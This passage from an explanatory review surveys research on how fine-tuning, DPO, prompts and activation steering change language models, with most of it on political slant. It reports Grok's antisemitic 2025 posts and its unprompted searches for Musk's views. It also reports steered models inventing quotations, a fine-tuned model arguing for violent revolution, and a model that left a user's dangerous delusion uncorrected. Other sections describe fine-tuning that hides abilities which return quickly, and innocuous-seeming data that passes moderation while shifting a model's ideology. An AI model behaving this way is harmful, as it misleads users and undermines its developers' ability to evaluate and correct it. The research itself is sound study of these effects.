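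Gradient descent, the update rule above, ends at (0.5, 0.5). For a statement labelled "Agree", the gradient for weight $i$ is $-(1-p)x_i$. Both inputs are 1 in every training example, so both weights always get the same correction. With a learning rate of 0.5, each weight rises by 0.37 in the first update. After four updates, each is about 0.53 and the model agrees with probability 0.74. This endpoint is also closer to the starting point (−0.5, −0.5) than (1.5, −0.5) is, at a distance of $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}$, or about 1.41, rather than 2.

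*Direction Matters* (2020) explains the same tendency for linear regression, a simple way of fitting a formula to data. When many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, gradient descent normally finds the one closest to where it started. Other algorithms can end up elsewhere. One example, mentioned in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), is coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time. In the toy model, it would go straight to (1.5, −0.5) if it adjusted the economics weight first. Even an algorithm's settings can affect where it ends up, according to *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018).

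The result depends on the model's internals as well. Suppose the toy model represented economics with a 2 instead of a 1. The economics weight would then get twice as large a correction, gradient descent would end at (0.5, 0), and the probability of agreeing about crime would rise only to 0.5. Real language models also change on subjects their training data left out, and Soligo and colleagues found that these models also tend to settle on the more general solution. A developer can discover such a change by asking the trained model about crime, but only if she thinks to ask. To predict the change from the training data, she would also need to know which features the model has and how strongly it represents them.

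### The same score by different routes

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers also tested them on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, when guessing would have given 50%.

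*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the better models as using syntax and the worse ones as using something like a bag of words, which ignores word order. The standard test alone would not have distinguished the two groups.

Different ways of fine-tuning can also produce models that are equally accurate on a task but differ internally. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on six classification tasks and found the same accuracy. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the main directions along which each weight matrix stretches its input, but LoRA often added strong new directions at nearly right angles to all the existing ones. Weakening these new directions after training restored some of the general language ability the models had lost and made them only slightly worse at the task they had learned.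 *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites another comparison, on more than 100 tasks, in which LoRA scored about two points lower on average. Capturing 90% of the variation in full fine-tuning's weight change took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter.

### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, considered three ways fine-tuning might affect the abilities a model already has. It might delete an old ability, make more use of another one, or leave the old ability in place and add a small transformation on top. They tested these possibilities on small networks of the same general type as language models. They compiled some of the networks from programs they had written, so they knew how those networks computed their answers before fine-tuning began. The others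 learned their tasks by training.

In one experiment, a network had learned to count how often the letter *a* occurs in a string, and had seen very few examples of counting *b*. Researchers then fine-tuned it to count *b* on strings that always had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so it could get every answer right by counting the *a*'s and adding one. It apparently learned to do this, since it did well on new strings only if they had the same pattern. When the researchers disabled between 5 and 15 neurons, the network could count *a* again and got worse at its new task. They called the computation these neurons carried out a wrapper.

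Two further results suggested that the old ability had survived. A simple classifier could still read the number of *a*'s from the fine-tuned network's activations. Retraining also restored the ability in about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a network first trained to count *b*, though this difference is small and would be weak evidence by itself.

A test closer to ordinary language used small models that write children's stories. The researchers trained models to write stories with plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop. In one version, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%, the same as for a model never trained on twists. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had one, compared with 31% of the other model's.

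These experiments show that fine-tuning can hide an ability while leaving it intact, but not that it always does so. Most of the tasks were artificial, and the learning rates were 10 or 100 times lower than in the original training. At the higher rate, and without a shortcut in the data, fine-tuning changed which letters a compiled network attended to.

Lee, Foote and colleagues later ran a stricter test in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities, on both Korean and English text, until the two matched almost perfectly. They also trained a new network, with random starting weights, to do the same. All three models now behaved alike, but when the researchers trained each of them on Korean, the formerly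 bilingual model learned it quickly, while the new network learned about as slowly as the English-only model. Fine-tuning had made the bilingual model behave as if it had never seen Korean without removing everything it had learned about the language.

### A way round the toxic neurons

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for something similar in preference training. They used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model from 2019, less abusive. Their analysis treats the output of an MLP as a sum with one term for each neuron:

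$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x).$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the MLP, and $f$ is a fixed function that stays near or below zero unless $k_i \cdot x$ is positive. A neuron responds strongly when $x$ lines up with its key vector $k_i$, and then adds its value vector $v_i$ to the activations. The researchers trained a classifier on more than half a million comments labelled as toxic or not, and used it to find the neurons whose value vectors pointed most strongly towards toxic language.

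After DPO, the model's average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the key and value vectors of the toxic neurons had hardly changed. Instead, many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted $x$ so that it lined up less well with the toxic neurons' keys, and the neurons responded less. To check this, the researchers made the key vectors of seven of these neurons ten times as long, and the score went back up to 0.458.

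Jain and colleagues found wrappers in a few places, often in the later half of a network, whereas DPO spread its changes over many layers. Lee and colleagues suspected that the difference arose because DPO, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, discourages the model from moving far from the original, but they did not test the idea.

Their account of the toxic neurons was incomplete. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They used activation patching to give the toxic neurons in each original model the activity they had after DPO, changing nothing else. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of these neurons moved the activations away from toxic language, and the others moved them towards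 it.

The first explanation passed an impressive test, since strengthening seven neurons did make GPT-2 medium abusive again. But the toxic neurons accounted for at most about a quarter of DPO's effect in that model. People can undo a change without reversing the process that produced it, or even knowing what that process was.

How much fine-tuning appears to change a model also depends on the measure. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on different tasks, using at most 2,000 examples for each. The activations before and after training pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 means an identical direction. But when Chopra compared the lists of features that a sparse autoencoder produced from those activations, the similarity fell as low as 0.557. Some of the affected features had no obvious connection with the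 task. However, the autoencoder had learned its features from the original model, so part of the difference could arise because it describes the fine-tuned copies less accurately. Barez and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents an existing feature, and that current methods of this kind can't tell a rotated feature from a new one.

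## How easily can a model's political answers be moved, and do companies get the politics they aim for?

A developer can often make a model more conservative by telling it to be conservative, without fine-tuning it. In experiments, a two-word label in the prompt has moved models' political answers by as much as seven points on a twenty-point scale. Companies that run chatbots can use the same methods and can also change the training, but more than once their chatbots have ended up with politics the companies did not intend.

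### Measuring a model's politics

Many studies use the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire written for people. It has 62 statements on subjects from corporate regulation to religion, and the model has to answer each one with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". The weighted answers to 17 of the statements give an economic score from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and those to the other 45 give a social score from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

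Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the test to seven models that anyone can download, in 14 languages and with 11 wordings of the instructions. The larger models tended to score further towards the libertarian left, and nearly all of them did so in English. But the smaller Aya Expanse model scored as authoritarian and right-wing in Turkish. Each model's weights were the same in every language, so a score describes a model's answers under certain conditions and may not hold under others.

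A questionnaire score can also differ from what the model writes when it isn't forced to choose. Suppose a model asked about rent control gives two arguments for it and two against. On a questionnaire that doesn't offer "it depends", the same model might give "agree" a probability of 0.52 and "disagree" 0.48. An experimenter who always takes the likelier answer will then record agreement every time, as though the model had a firm view.

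A model's political answers also depend on the layout and wording of the question. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the order of the options moved the average social score of one small model, Mistral-7B, by 1.27 points, and rewording the prompt moved it by 1.51.

Free answers avoid the forced choice, but someone has to judge how left-wing an essay is. They can also give a different result. Gurgurov and colleagues cite a comparison of Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, in which free answers were more right-leaning and libertarian, while multiple-choice questions often produced neutrality or a refusal. Asking for an essay is the better way to learn how a chatbot will help with a school essay, while a questionnaire is better suited to comparing thousands of conditions with little effort.

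### Telling the model who it is

Bernardelle and colleagues took 200,000 short descriptions of imaginary people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach, and had seven open models take the compass test as each person. They then repeated the test with the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" added to each description. The table shows the average change after adding each label. Positive numbers are moves to the right on economic questions, or towards authoritarian answers on social questions.

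| Model | "Right-authoritarian": economic | "Right-authoritarian": social | "Left-libertarian": economic | "Left-libertarian": social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
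| Llama-3.3-70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction, and it moved the three largest a long way. The left-libertarian label had smaller effects, probably in part because most of the characters already gave left-libertarian answers and had less room to move. That can't explain why three of the four small models moved right on economics under this label. Qwen2.5-7B moved further right under it than under the right-authoritarian label. American libertarians usually favour free markets, so the small models may have responded more to "libertarian" than to "left". A developer who assumed that the label would move these models in the direction it names would have been wrong.

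The size of a shift also needs comparing with the effect of rephrasing the prompt. The left-libertarian label moved Mistral-7B's social score by 1.25 points, less than rephrasing did. For Llama-3.1-70B, rephrasing moved the social score by about half a point and the right-authoritarian label moved it by more than seven, so the label clearly had an effect beyond that of wording.

Character descriptions with no added political label also shifted the answers. Characters from the business world gave more right-wing answers on economics than the average character, and characters interested in history gave more left-wing ones. The differences came mostly from a few statements, such as those on regulating companies and treating drinking water as a product. A bakery owner who tells her assistant that it is an experienced businesswoman might therefore unintentionally shift its answers about corporate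 regulation, though nobody has tested this case.

### Five shades of politics

Earlier fine-tuning studies, including one by Chen and colleagues in 2024, had mostly pushed models towards either the left or the right. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tried to make models take five positions in American politics: progressive left, left-wing, centre, right-wing and conservative right. They collected statements by 447 politicians and grouped the politicians by whose bills they had co-sponsored. OpenAI's GPT-4o helped turn the statements into questions and answers, about 2,100 for the centre and up to 6,800 for the progressive left. The researchers added other exercises, such as ranking statements and filling gaps in party manifestos, then fine-tuned three models with low-rank adapters on a modest graphics card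 with 16 gigabytes of memory.

On the economic scale of the compass test, the progressive-left and centre models were 2.44 points apart when they were only given a prompt naming their ideology, and 7.38 points apart after fine-tuning without that prompt. Neighbouring positions were much harder to separate. After fine-tuning, the progressive-left and left-wing models differed by about 1 point and the two right-wing models by about 1.9, but neither difference was statistically significant. Adding the prompt to the fine-tuned models did not help separate neighbouring positions.

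The researchers also asked each model whether it would co-sponsor 1,000 bills from Congress, and compared its choices with those of real politicians in its group. The fine-tuned version came closer than the prompted version to the real politicians' average in only 8 of the 15 combinations of model and position, although the researchers conclude that fine-tuning consistently did better. Its mean distance from that average was about 1.0 standard deviation, compared with 1.3 for the prompted version. For the progressive left, all three models came closer with a prompt alone. Fine-tuning made the models' answers to a questionnaire much more extreme, but did not always make them act more like the people whose views they had learned.

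### Pushing on the activations

Activation steering can also change a model's political answers. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, worked with three models of about seven billion weights each. They asked each model to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians and recorded the activations of every attention head. They then fitted a linear probe to each head, which uses a weighted sum of the head's activations to predict how conservative the politician is. They measured conservatism with DW-NOMINATE, a score from −1 to 1 that political scientists calculate from voting records. For politicians not used to fit the probes, the best heads' predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores.

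The probe's weights form a vector, and adding this vector to the head's activations should push the text to the right:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta.$$

Here $x$ is the head's activation vector, $\theta$ the probe's weights, $\sigma$ the typical spread of the activations, and $\alpha$ the steering strength, with negative values pushing to the left. The researchers steered between 16 and 96 heads at once and had the models write 1,134 short essays on nine issues, including abortion, immigration and free speech. GPT-4o rated each essay's slant on a seven-point scale. On a sample of the essays, its ratings agreed closely with those of ten people from across the political spectrum.

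Stronger steering produced more slanted essays in all three models, but with many exceptions. The correlation between strength and slant was 0.61 for Llama-2-7b-chat and a little under 0.4 for the other two models. A correlation of 0.4 means strength accounts for about a sixth of the variation in slant. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and less well on free speech and trust in science. Steering to the left also made essays on gun control and climate change much longer, and steering beyond a strength of 30 in either direction made the text incoherent.

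Gurgurov and colleagues used a similar method on one of their seven models, Llama-3.1-8B. They made each head's steering vector from its average activations on liberal and on conservative texts, and steered 256 of the model's 1,024 heads. In English, this moved the compass scores in the intended direction for all 11 wordings. The same vectors, made from English texts, also shifted the answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. But the model sometimes stopped answering the question. When they steered it left in Turkish at the strength used in English, refusals and irrelevant answers rose from an average of 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62 statements, so a political score based on the remaining answers doesn't mean very much.

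Free text shows other kinds of damage that a questionnaire would miss. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found a direction in the same model that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats, and pushed along it while the model completed 150 sentences on contested issues. When pushed left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" by describing comprehensive insurance for every American. When pushed right, it described a nightmare for taxpayers and attributed this view to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks, in a quotation that Tam could not trace. The model repeatedly invented quotations from people on the side it was pushed towards.

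Of the five sentences that Tam prints in full, two reversed their position as intended and a third, about Bernie Sanders, changed its tone. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam pushed. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, pushing left produced text in which Barack Obama called it a grave threat to democracy, and pushing right produced a complaint about Donald Trump followed by an argument that a court of 13 would be constitutional. Removing the partisan direction did not make the model neutral. It then completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that the model may represent partisanship along more than one direction, or that later layers may restore what the intervention removed.

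### Grok in 2025

The best-known public attempt to change a chatbot's politics involves Grok, made by xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. Grok also answers posts on Musk's social network, X. Musk has said he wants it to seek the truth above all. In December 2023, after a test placed it on the libertarian left, he promised to move it closer to politically neutral. In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this a major fail and said Grok was parroting the traditional media.

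By then xAI was publishing Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. It had started doing so after Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts in May. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. In early July it added instructions to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated.

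On 8 July Grok began posting antisemitic remarks on X. It praised Hitler, made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". That day xAI deleted many of the posts and removed the line about politically incorrect claims. Musk wrote that Grok had been too compliant with its users and too eager to please.

Many people concluded that the deleted line had caused the posts. The timing fits, and the fact that xAI removed the line suggests that the company suspected the same thing. But on 12 July xAI gave a somewhat different account. It said that an update to the software around the model had accidentally brought back old instructions for about 16 hours. One described Grok as not afraid to offend politically correct people, and another told it to match the tone and language of the post it was answering. According to xAI, this led Grok to copy extremist posts on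 X instead of refusing to go along with them. The company said it had found the responsible instructions by removing parts of the prompt to see what changed.

The published prompt, the posts and the deletions are publicly documented. The restored instructions and the experiments are known only from xAI's statement, and outsiders could not rerun the experiments because they had neither the model's weights nor the full prompt from that day. There is no evidence that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler, and the company's behaviour afterwards suggests the opposite. If xAI's account is right, the episode is a clear off-target effect, because the company wanted a blunt, engaging chatbot and got one that any extremist could lead. The experiments would also show which sentences in the prompt mattered, but not how the model got from an instruction about tone to a defence of Hitler.

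Days later, xAI released Grok 4. Users who asked its opinion on subjects such as Israel and Palestine noticed that it sometimes searched for what Musk had written about them. The published prompt contained no instruction to do this. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but was xAI's product, and so looked for the views of the company or its owner. The company then changed the prompt to tell Grok not to base its answers on those views.

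xAI did move Grok's politics in roughly the direction Musk wanted, although these failures got most of the attention. *The New York Times* asked successive versions of Grok a set of survey questions. It reported in September 2025 that, by 11 July, the answers to more than half of them had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while the answers to about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes, and only Grok's results had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

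### Six chatbots and thirty words

In June 2026 *The Washington Post* put political questions to six chatbots and classified the arguments in their answers as left, right or both. Musk wanted Grok to be neutral, but it still skewed left more often than not, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. So did Arya, which the social network Gab presents as a conservative chatbot. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most one-sided, offering only left-wing arguments 80% of the time and only right-wing ones just once, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. Anthropic's Claude also leaned left to some degree, as Wulfsohn (2026) notes in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*.

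Arya's result is surprising after Bernardelle and colleagues' experiment, in which a two-word label moved every model to the right. The newspaper's method may partly explain it. AInauten reports that the newspaper used the companies' programming interfaces, limited answers to 30 words and left out personalisation. If a company produces its chatbot's politics mainly with a system prompt that the programming interface doesn't include, such a test will measure the underlying model and not the product. The word limit also leaves little room for a second point of view, but it can't be the whole explanation because Gemini's answers usually included one.

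Different tests can place closely related models far apart politically. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 42 models to pretend to be members of the House of Representatives and vote on 1,221 bills and resolutions that had reached the floor of Congress. It then mapped the models alongside real politicians by how similarly they voted. The models covered nearly the whole distance between the two parties, and GPT-5.4 was among the most conservative-leaning. OpenAI may have changed something between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but it is more likely that playing a politician who votes on a bill and answering a contested question in 30 words bring out different behaviour. The newspaper's test is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.5 usually gives one side when it has to be brief, but not that it is left-wing in general.

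### The companies' own tests

OpenAI says that ChatGPT should be objective by default. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes OpenAI's test, which used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, written from various political points of view, some in angry or loaded language. A language model graded the answers for five faults, including stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side and dismissing the user's view. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 30% better than its earlier models. The faults appeared mainly with emotionally charged prompts, and strongly charged liberal ones had the largest effect. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's answers in actual use showed signs of political bias.

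That estimate is a share of all ChatGPT's answers, while the 80% in the newspaper's test is a share of its answers to political questions, so both can be true. The newspaper also tested a later model. Most people ask ChatGPT about subjects such as recipes, code and homework, so even a model that was biased in every political answer would have a low rate overall. The overall rate is therefore not useful for judging whether ChatGPT is fair on abortion.

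In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic set itself the more specific goal of having Claude help people on both sides equally well. Its test used 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing from opposite positions, for example an essay in favour of a Democratic health policy and one in favour of a Republican policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two answers were equally thorough, engaged and willing. The share of pairs judged even-handed was 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. These results call for caution because Anthropic wrote the test and used its own model as the grader, but deliberate self-flattery seems unlikely given that two competitors scored higher than Claude.

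Grok's 96% score is compatible with the leftward tilt *The Washington Post* later found, because the two tests check for different aims and a company could achieve either one without the other. A model can write equally good essays for both parties when asked and still mention only one side when the prompt doesn't specify one.

### Who is asking?

None of these tests covers ChatGPT's memory, which lets it use a user's earlier conversations in later answers. To find out whether this changes its political answers, researchers at Princeton University recruited 160 American users in five states with close Senate races, in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections. A browser extension sent the same election questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favouring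 the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans). The judges were not shown whether memory had been on.

The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) compared the slant of answers with and without memory. Two answers without memory already differed somewhat, and an answer with memory differed from one without it by only about 0.1 points more than that on a seven-point scale. On average, memory moved the answers slightly towards the user's own party. The slant came from what the answers emphasised, not from their tone or sources.

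This analysis is preliminary, and a tenth of a point is small for one person, though it could matter more across millions of users. The audit also shows one of the clearest successes for any company, OpenAI's long effort to keep ChatGPT from endorsing candidates. In the week before an election, participants using their own accounts and saved memories asked ChatGPT outright whom they should vote for, and the judges found a recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers.

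The political aims that companies have met are mostly narrow ones, such as not endorsing a candidate, giving both sides and helping both parties equally well. A tester can check these in a single answer or a pair of answers, and a developer can train a model to do them directly. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got good results on them. Companies have done worse when they wanted a model to hold a particular position on the political spectrum. Musk wanted Grok to be neutral and Gab wanted Arya to be conservative, but in the largest newspaper comparison neither model met that aim, at least by default. Neutrality is also hard to aim at because the midpoint depends on the test. A company could adjust its model until it scored zero on the Political Compass and still find that it voted with the Republicans, or that it was neutral in English and right-wing in Turkish.

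## Does a change of values stay where it was put?

A change of values usually spreads beyond its target. Fine-tuning a model on one political subject will probably also shift its answers on other political subjects, and sometimes on subjects that have little to do with politics.

*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether fine-tuning a model on slanted answers about one subject also changes its answers about others. It covered six subjects, including guns, immigration, race and science. GPT-4 wrote about 1,000 questions on each, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to every question. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B on one side's answers about one subject, after removing any question that touched on the other five. They classed each model's answers as left-leaning, right-leaning or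 neutral, and scored the model by its right-leaning share minus its left-leaning share. GPT-3.5 trained on right-leaning answers about race also became strongly right-leaning on science.

Training Llama-2-7B on a hundred answers about gender and sexuality was enough to shift its positions on economics and race. A hundred left-leaning answers moved its immigration score from near zero to about −0.7, but a hundred right-leaning ones hardly moved it. The models' scores on the Political Compass Test, calculated with the test's own formula, also moved in the expected directions. This suggests that the models had not just learned a partisan writing style that GPT-4 recognised when judging their answers.

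Anyone who trains a model on these answers knows the answers are political, but many companies fine-tune on material they don't consider political, such as advice on pricing or hiring.

### Two hundred answers about economics

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) studied what such material does in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They started with 200 technical questions about economics, such as what determines the best tax base. For each question, Claude Opus 4 wrote a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer, all in dry academic prose. The right-leaning answer about the tax base favours taxing consumption over capital, and the left-leaning one points out that wealth is concentrated at the top. They told Claude to avoid parties, politicians and culture-war topics. They also checked that the answers were factually defensible, and every set passed OpenAI's moderation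 check for fine-tuning data.

They then fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set to make Econ-Right, Econ-Left and Econ-Balanced. They fine-tuned other models on 100 short answers about musical taste, 100 about food safety, 62 about business finance and 50 about workplace policy.

To see how far each change had spread, they asked the models open questions in ten categories that the economics answers didn't cover, such as criminal justice, health and history before 1900. GPT-4.1 also served as the judge and gave each answer a score from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). The shift on a prompt $p$ is

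$$\Delta(p) = \bar{s}(p, m_{\mathrm{ft}}) - \bar{s}(p, m_{\mathrm{base}}),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score over several answers, $m_{\mathrm{ft}}$ the fine-tuned model and $m_{\mathrm{base}}$ the original one. If the original model's answers to a question about prisons average 0.65 and the fine-tuned model's average 0.33, the shift is −0.32, a move to the right.

The researchers also wrote 85 prompts to draw out extreme right-wing views, such as race science, and 85 to draw out extreme left-wing ones, such as support for political violence. The judge scored the models' answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1 (fully extreme). The table shows how five of the models scored on these prompts and on the Political Compass Test.

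| Model | Mean shift, ten categories | Extreme right-wing prompts | Extreme left-wing prompts | Compass, economic | Compass, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | – | 0.09 | 0.11 | −8.4 | −8.1 |
| Econ-Right | −0.20 | 0.28 | 0.31 | −4.0 | −6.6 |
| Econ-Balanced | −0.05 | 0.28 | 0.22 | −3.5 | −5.7 |
| Econ-Left | +0.20 | 0.17 | 0.37 | −10.0 | −9.5 |
| Music-Right | −0.22 | 0.65 | 0.30 | +3.4 | +6.1 |
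| Music-Left | +0.15 | 0.28 | 0.40 | −9.6 | −8.8 |

Econ-Right moved right in all ten categories, most on criminal justice and least on cultural taste, and Econ-Left moved left in all ten. When prompted to make the case for violent revolution, Econ-Left generated the argument that a real redistribution of power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it, although nothing in the 200 textbook answers about taxes and regulation recommends violence.

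Graham and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge answers written by copies of itself, which could bias the scores. When three other models scored the same answers, the shifts correlated at 0.98 or higher with those found using GPT-4.1. In a version with no judge, each model chose between a right-coded and a left-coded answer to 159 questions. The original model chose the left-coded answer 70% of the time, compared with 42% for Econ-Right and 86% for Econ-Left.

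This second test also raises a doubt about whether "values" is the right word for what changed. When the researchers swapped the order of the two options, Econ-Right's usual choice changed on 40% of the questions, compared with 18% for the original model and 4% for Econ-Left. We would doubt that a person had a real opinion on prisons if their answer depended on which option came first. Econ-Right did move to the right on average, but it had no stable position on many individual questions.

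### The balanced model

Econ-Balanced was fine-tuned on even-handed answers to the same 200 questions, so comparing it with Econ-Right helps separate the effect of the answers' slant from the effect of fine-tuning on academic economics in general. Econ-Balanced moved only a quarter as far as Econ-Right on the ten categories, but it scored just as high on the extreme right-wing prompts and moved slightly further on both scales of the compass test.

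Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics is somewhat right-wing by GPT-4.1's standards. The scoring may also explain part of the result. The judge is instructed to give a poor score to answers that treat bigotry as a question with two sides, and a model trained on 200 balanced answers may well give such answers. On the compass test, a model that has learned to present both sides will tend to choose milder answers, which move it to the right because the original model starts near the far left corner.

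The fairer comparison is therefore between Econ-Right and Econ-Balanced. When the researchers repeated the extreme right-wing prompts with five answers to each instead of three, the original model scored 0.14, Econ-Balanced 0.29 and Econ-Right 0.40. More than half of Econ-Right's increase also appeared in Econ-Balanced, which was meant to have no slant. Fine-tuning seems to have made all these models less likely to push back, whatever the politics of the data. Econ-Right's higher score on the extreme left-wing prompts fits this explanation, because training on right-wing economics is unlikely to make a model favour revolution.

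*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) covers nearly 2,700 test results from models fine-tuned for tasks such as summarisation and answering questions. Fine-tuning significantly changed the models' political scores, but the size of the change depended on the wording of the prompt, so the effect of fine-tuning is hard to separate from the effect of the test itself.

The tone of the training answers, as well as their content, affects how far they shift the model's politics. Graham and colleagues had Claude rewrite the economics answers in the friendly style of a chat assistant, keeping every argument. The right-leaning version then shifted the model by 0.13 on average instead of 0.20.

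### Country music and sports teams

Music-Right had the largest effect in the table, although its training data was only 100 short answers to questions such as "Do you prefer country music or hip-hop?" None of them mentioned a party, a politician or a policy. On the compass test, the model moved from the libertarian left to the authoritarian right. The researchers also gave it the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German quiz that compares people's views with the parties' positions. The original model's answers were closest to the Greens' positions, while Music-Right's were closest to those of the far-right AfD. Agreement with the AfD rose from 24% to 89%, even though the quiz was in German and about German politics.

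The answers expressed more than musical taste. One recommends Johnny Cash for children because the songs are real and the lyrics "aren't filthy", a moral attitude that many people would associate with conservatives. When six language models from different companies classified the answers without seeing the labels, they mostly agreed on which side each answer belonged to. No human raters classified the answers, but what language models associate with country music matters more for this purpose.

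Terry (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* and got a very different result. He trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to name favourite teams from coastal American states, and another to name teams from the South. He fine-tuned each copy on just under 100 examples, all answering the same question with a team's name. Terry wrote nine political questions in advance and predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative.

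Both models changed a lot, but in much the same way. Both supported gun rights more strongly than the original model did, which sounds conservative, but they also supported abortion more strongly. The original model rated its support for the immigration agency ICE at 5 out of 9, while both fine-tuned models often rated theirs at 0. When Terry asked them to explain unusual ratings, they sometimes contradicted themselves, and the coastal model explained one answer about abortion with a sentence about taco ingredients.

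Terry offers two explanations that have nothing to do with sport. The original model usually says it has no personal opinions, and training on favourite teams may have taught it to have some. Or the fine-tuning may have damaged the model and made its ratings partly random. A third copy trained to name a favourite ice cream would have helped show whether the teams mattered. Without that comparison, his experiment is good evidence that a change can spread, but only weak evidence about the cause.

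The two studies started from much the same idea, that a model trained on someone's tastes will pick up the politics that usually go with them. This happened with country music but not with Southern football. The answers about music were sentences that expressed an attitude, while the answers about football were only names, and the models came from different companies. Any of these differences could explain why the results differed.

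### Data that passes every check

A company could easily use some of these data sets without noticing anything political in them. The 50 answers on workplace policy read as if a progressive human resources consultant wrote them. One advises caution about requiring everyone to return to the office five days a week, because such a rule is harder on carers and disabled staff. A model trained on these answers moved about 90% as far to the left as Econ-Left. The right-leaning answers on business finance topics such as issuing bonds moved the model about 73% as far to the right as Econ-Right.

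One version of the food safety answers was written in the voice of a wellness magazine but was accurate, so checking it for factual errors would have found nothing wrong. Graham and colleagues tested a model trained on these answers with 40 prompts in which a user describes a dangerous delusion or plan, such as giving up insulin. The judge scored how firmly the model pushed back, from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.74 and the wellness model 0.58. When a user blamed a 5G phone mast for intrusive thoughts, the wellness model was sympathetic but didn't correct the mistake.

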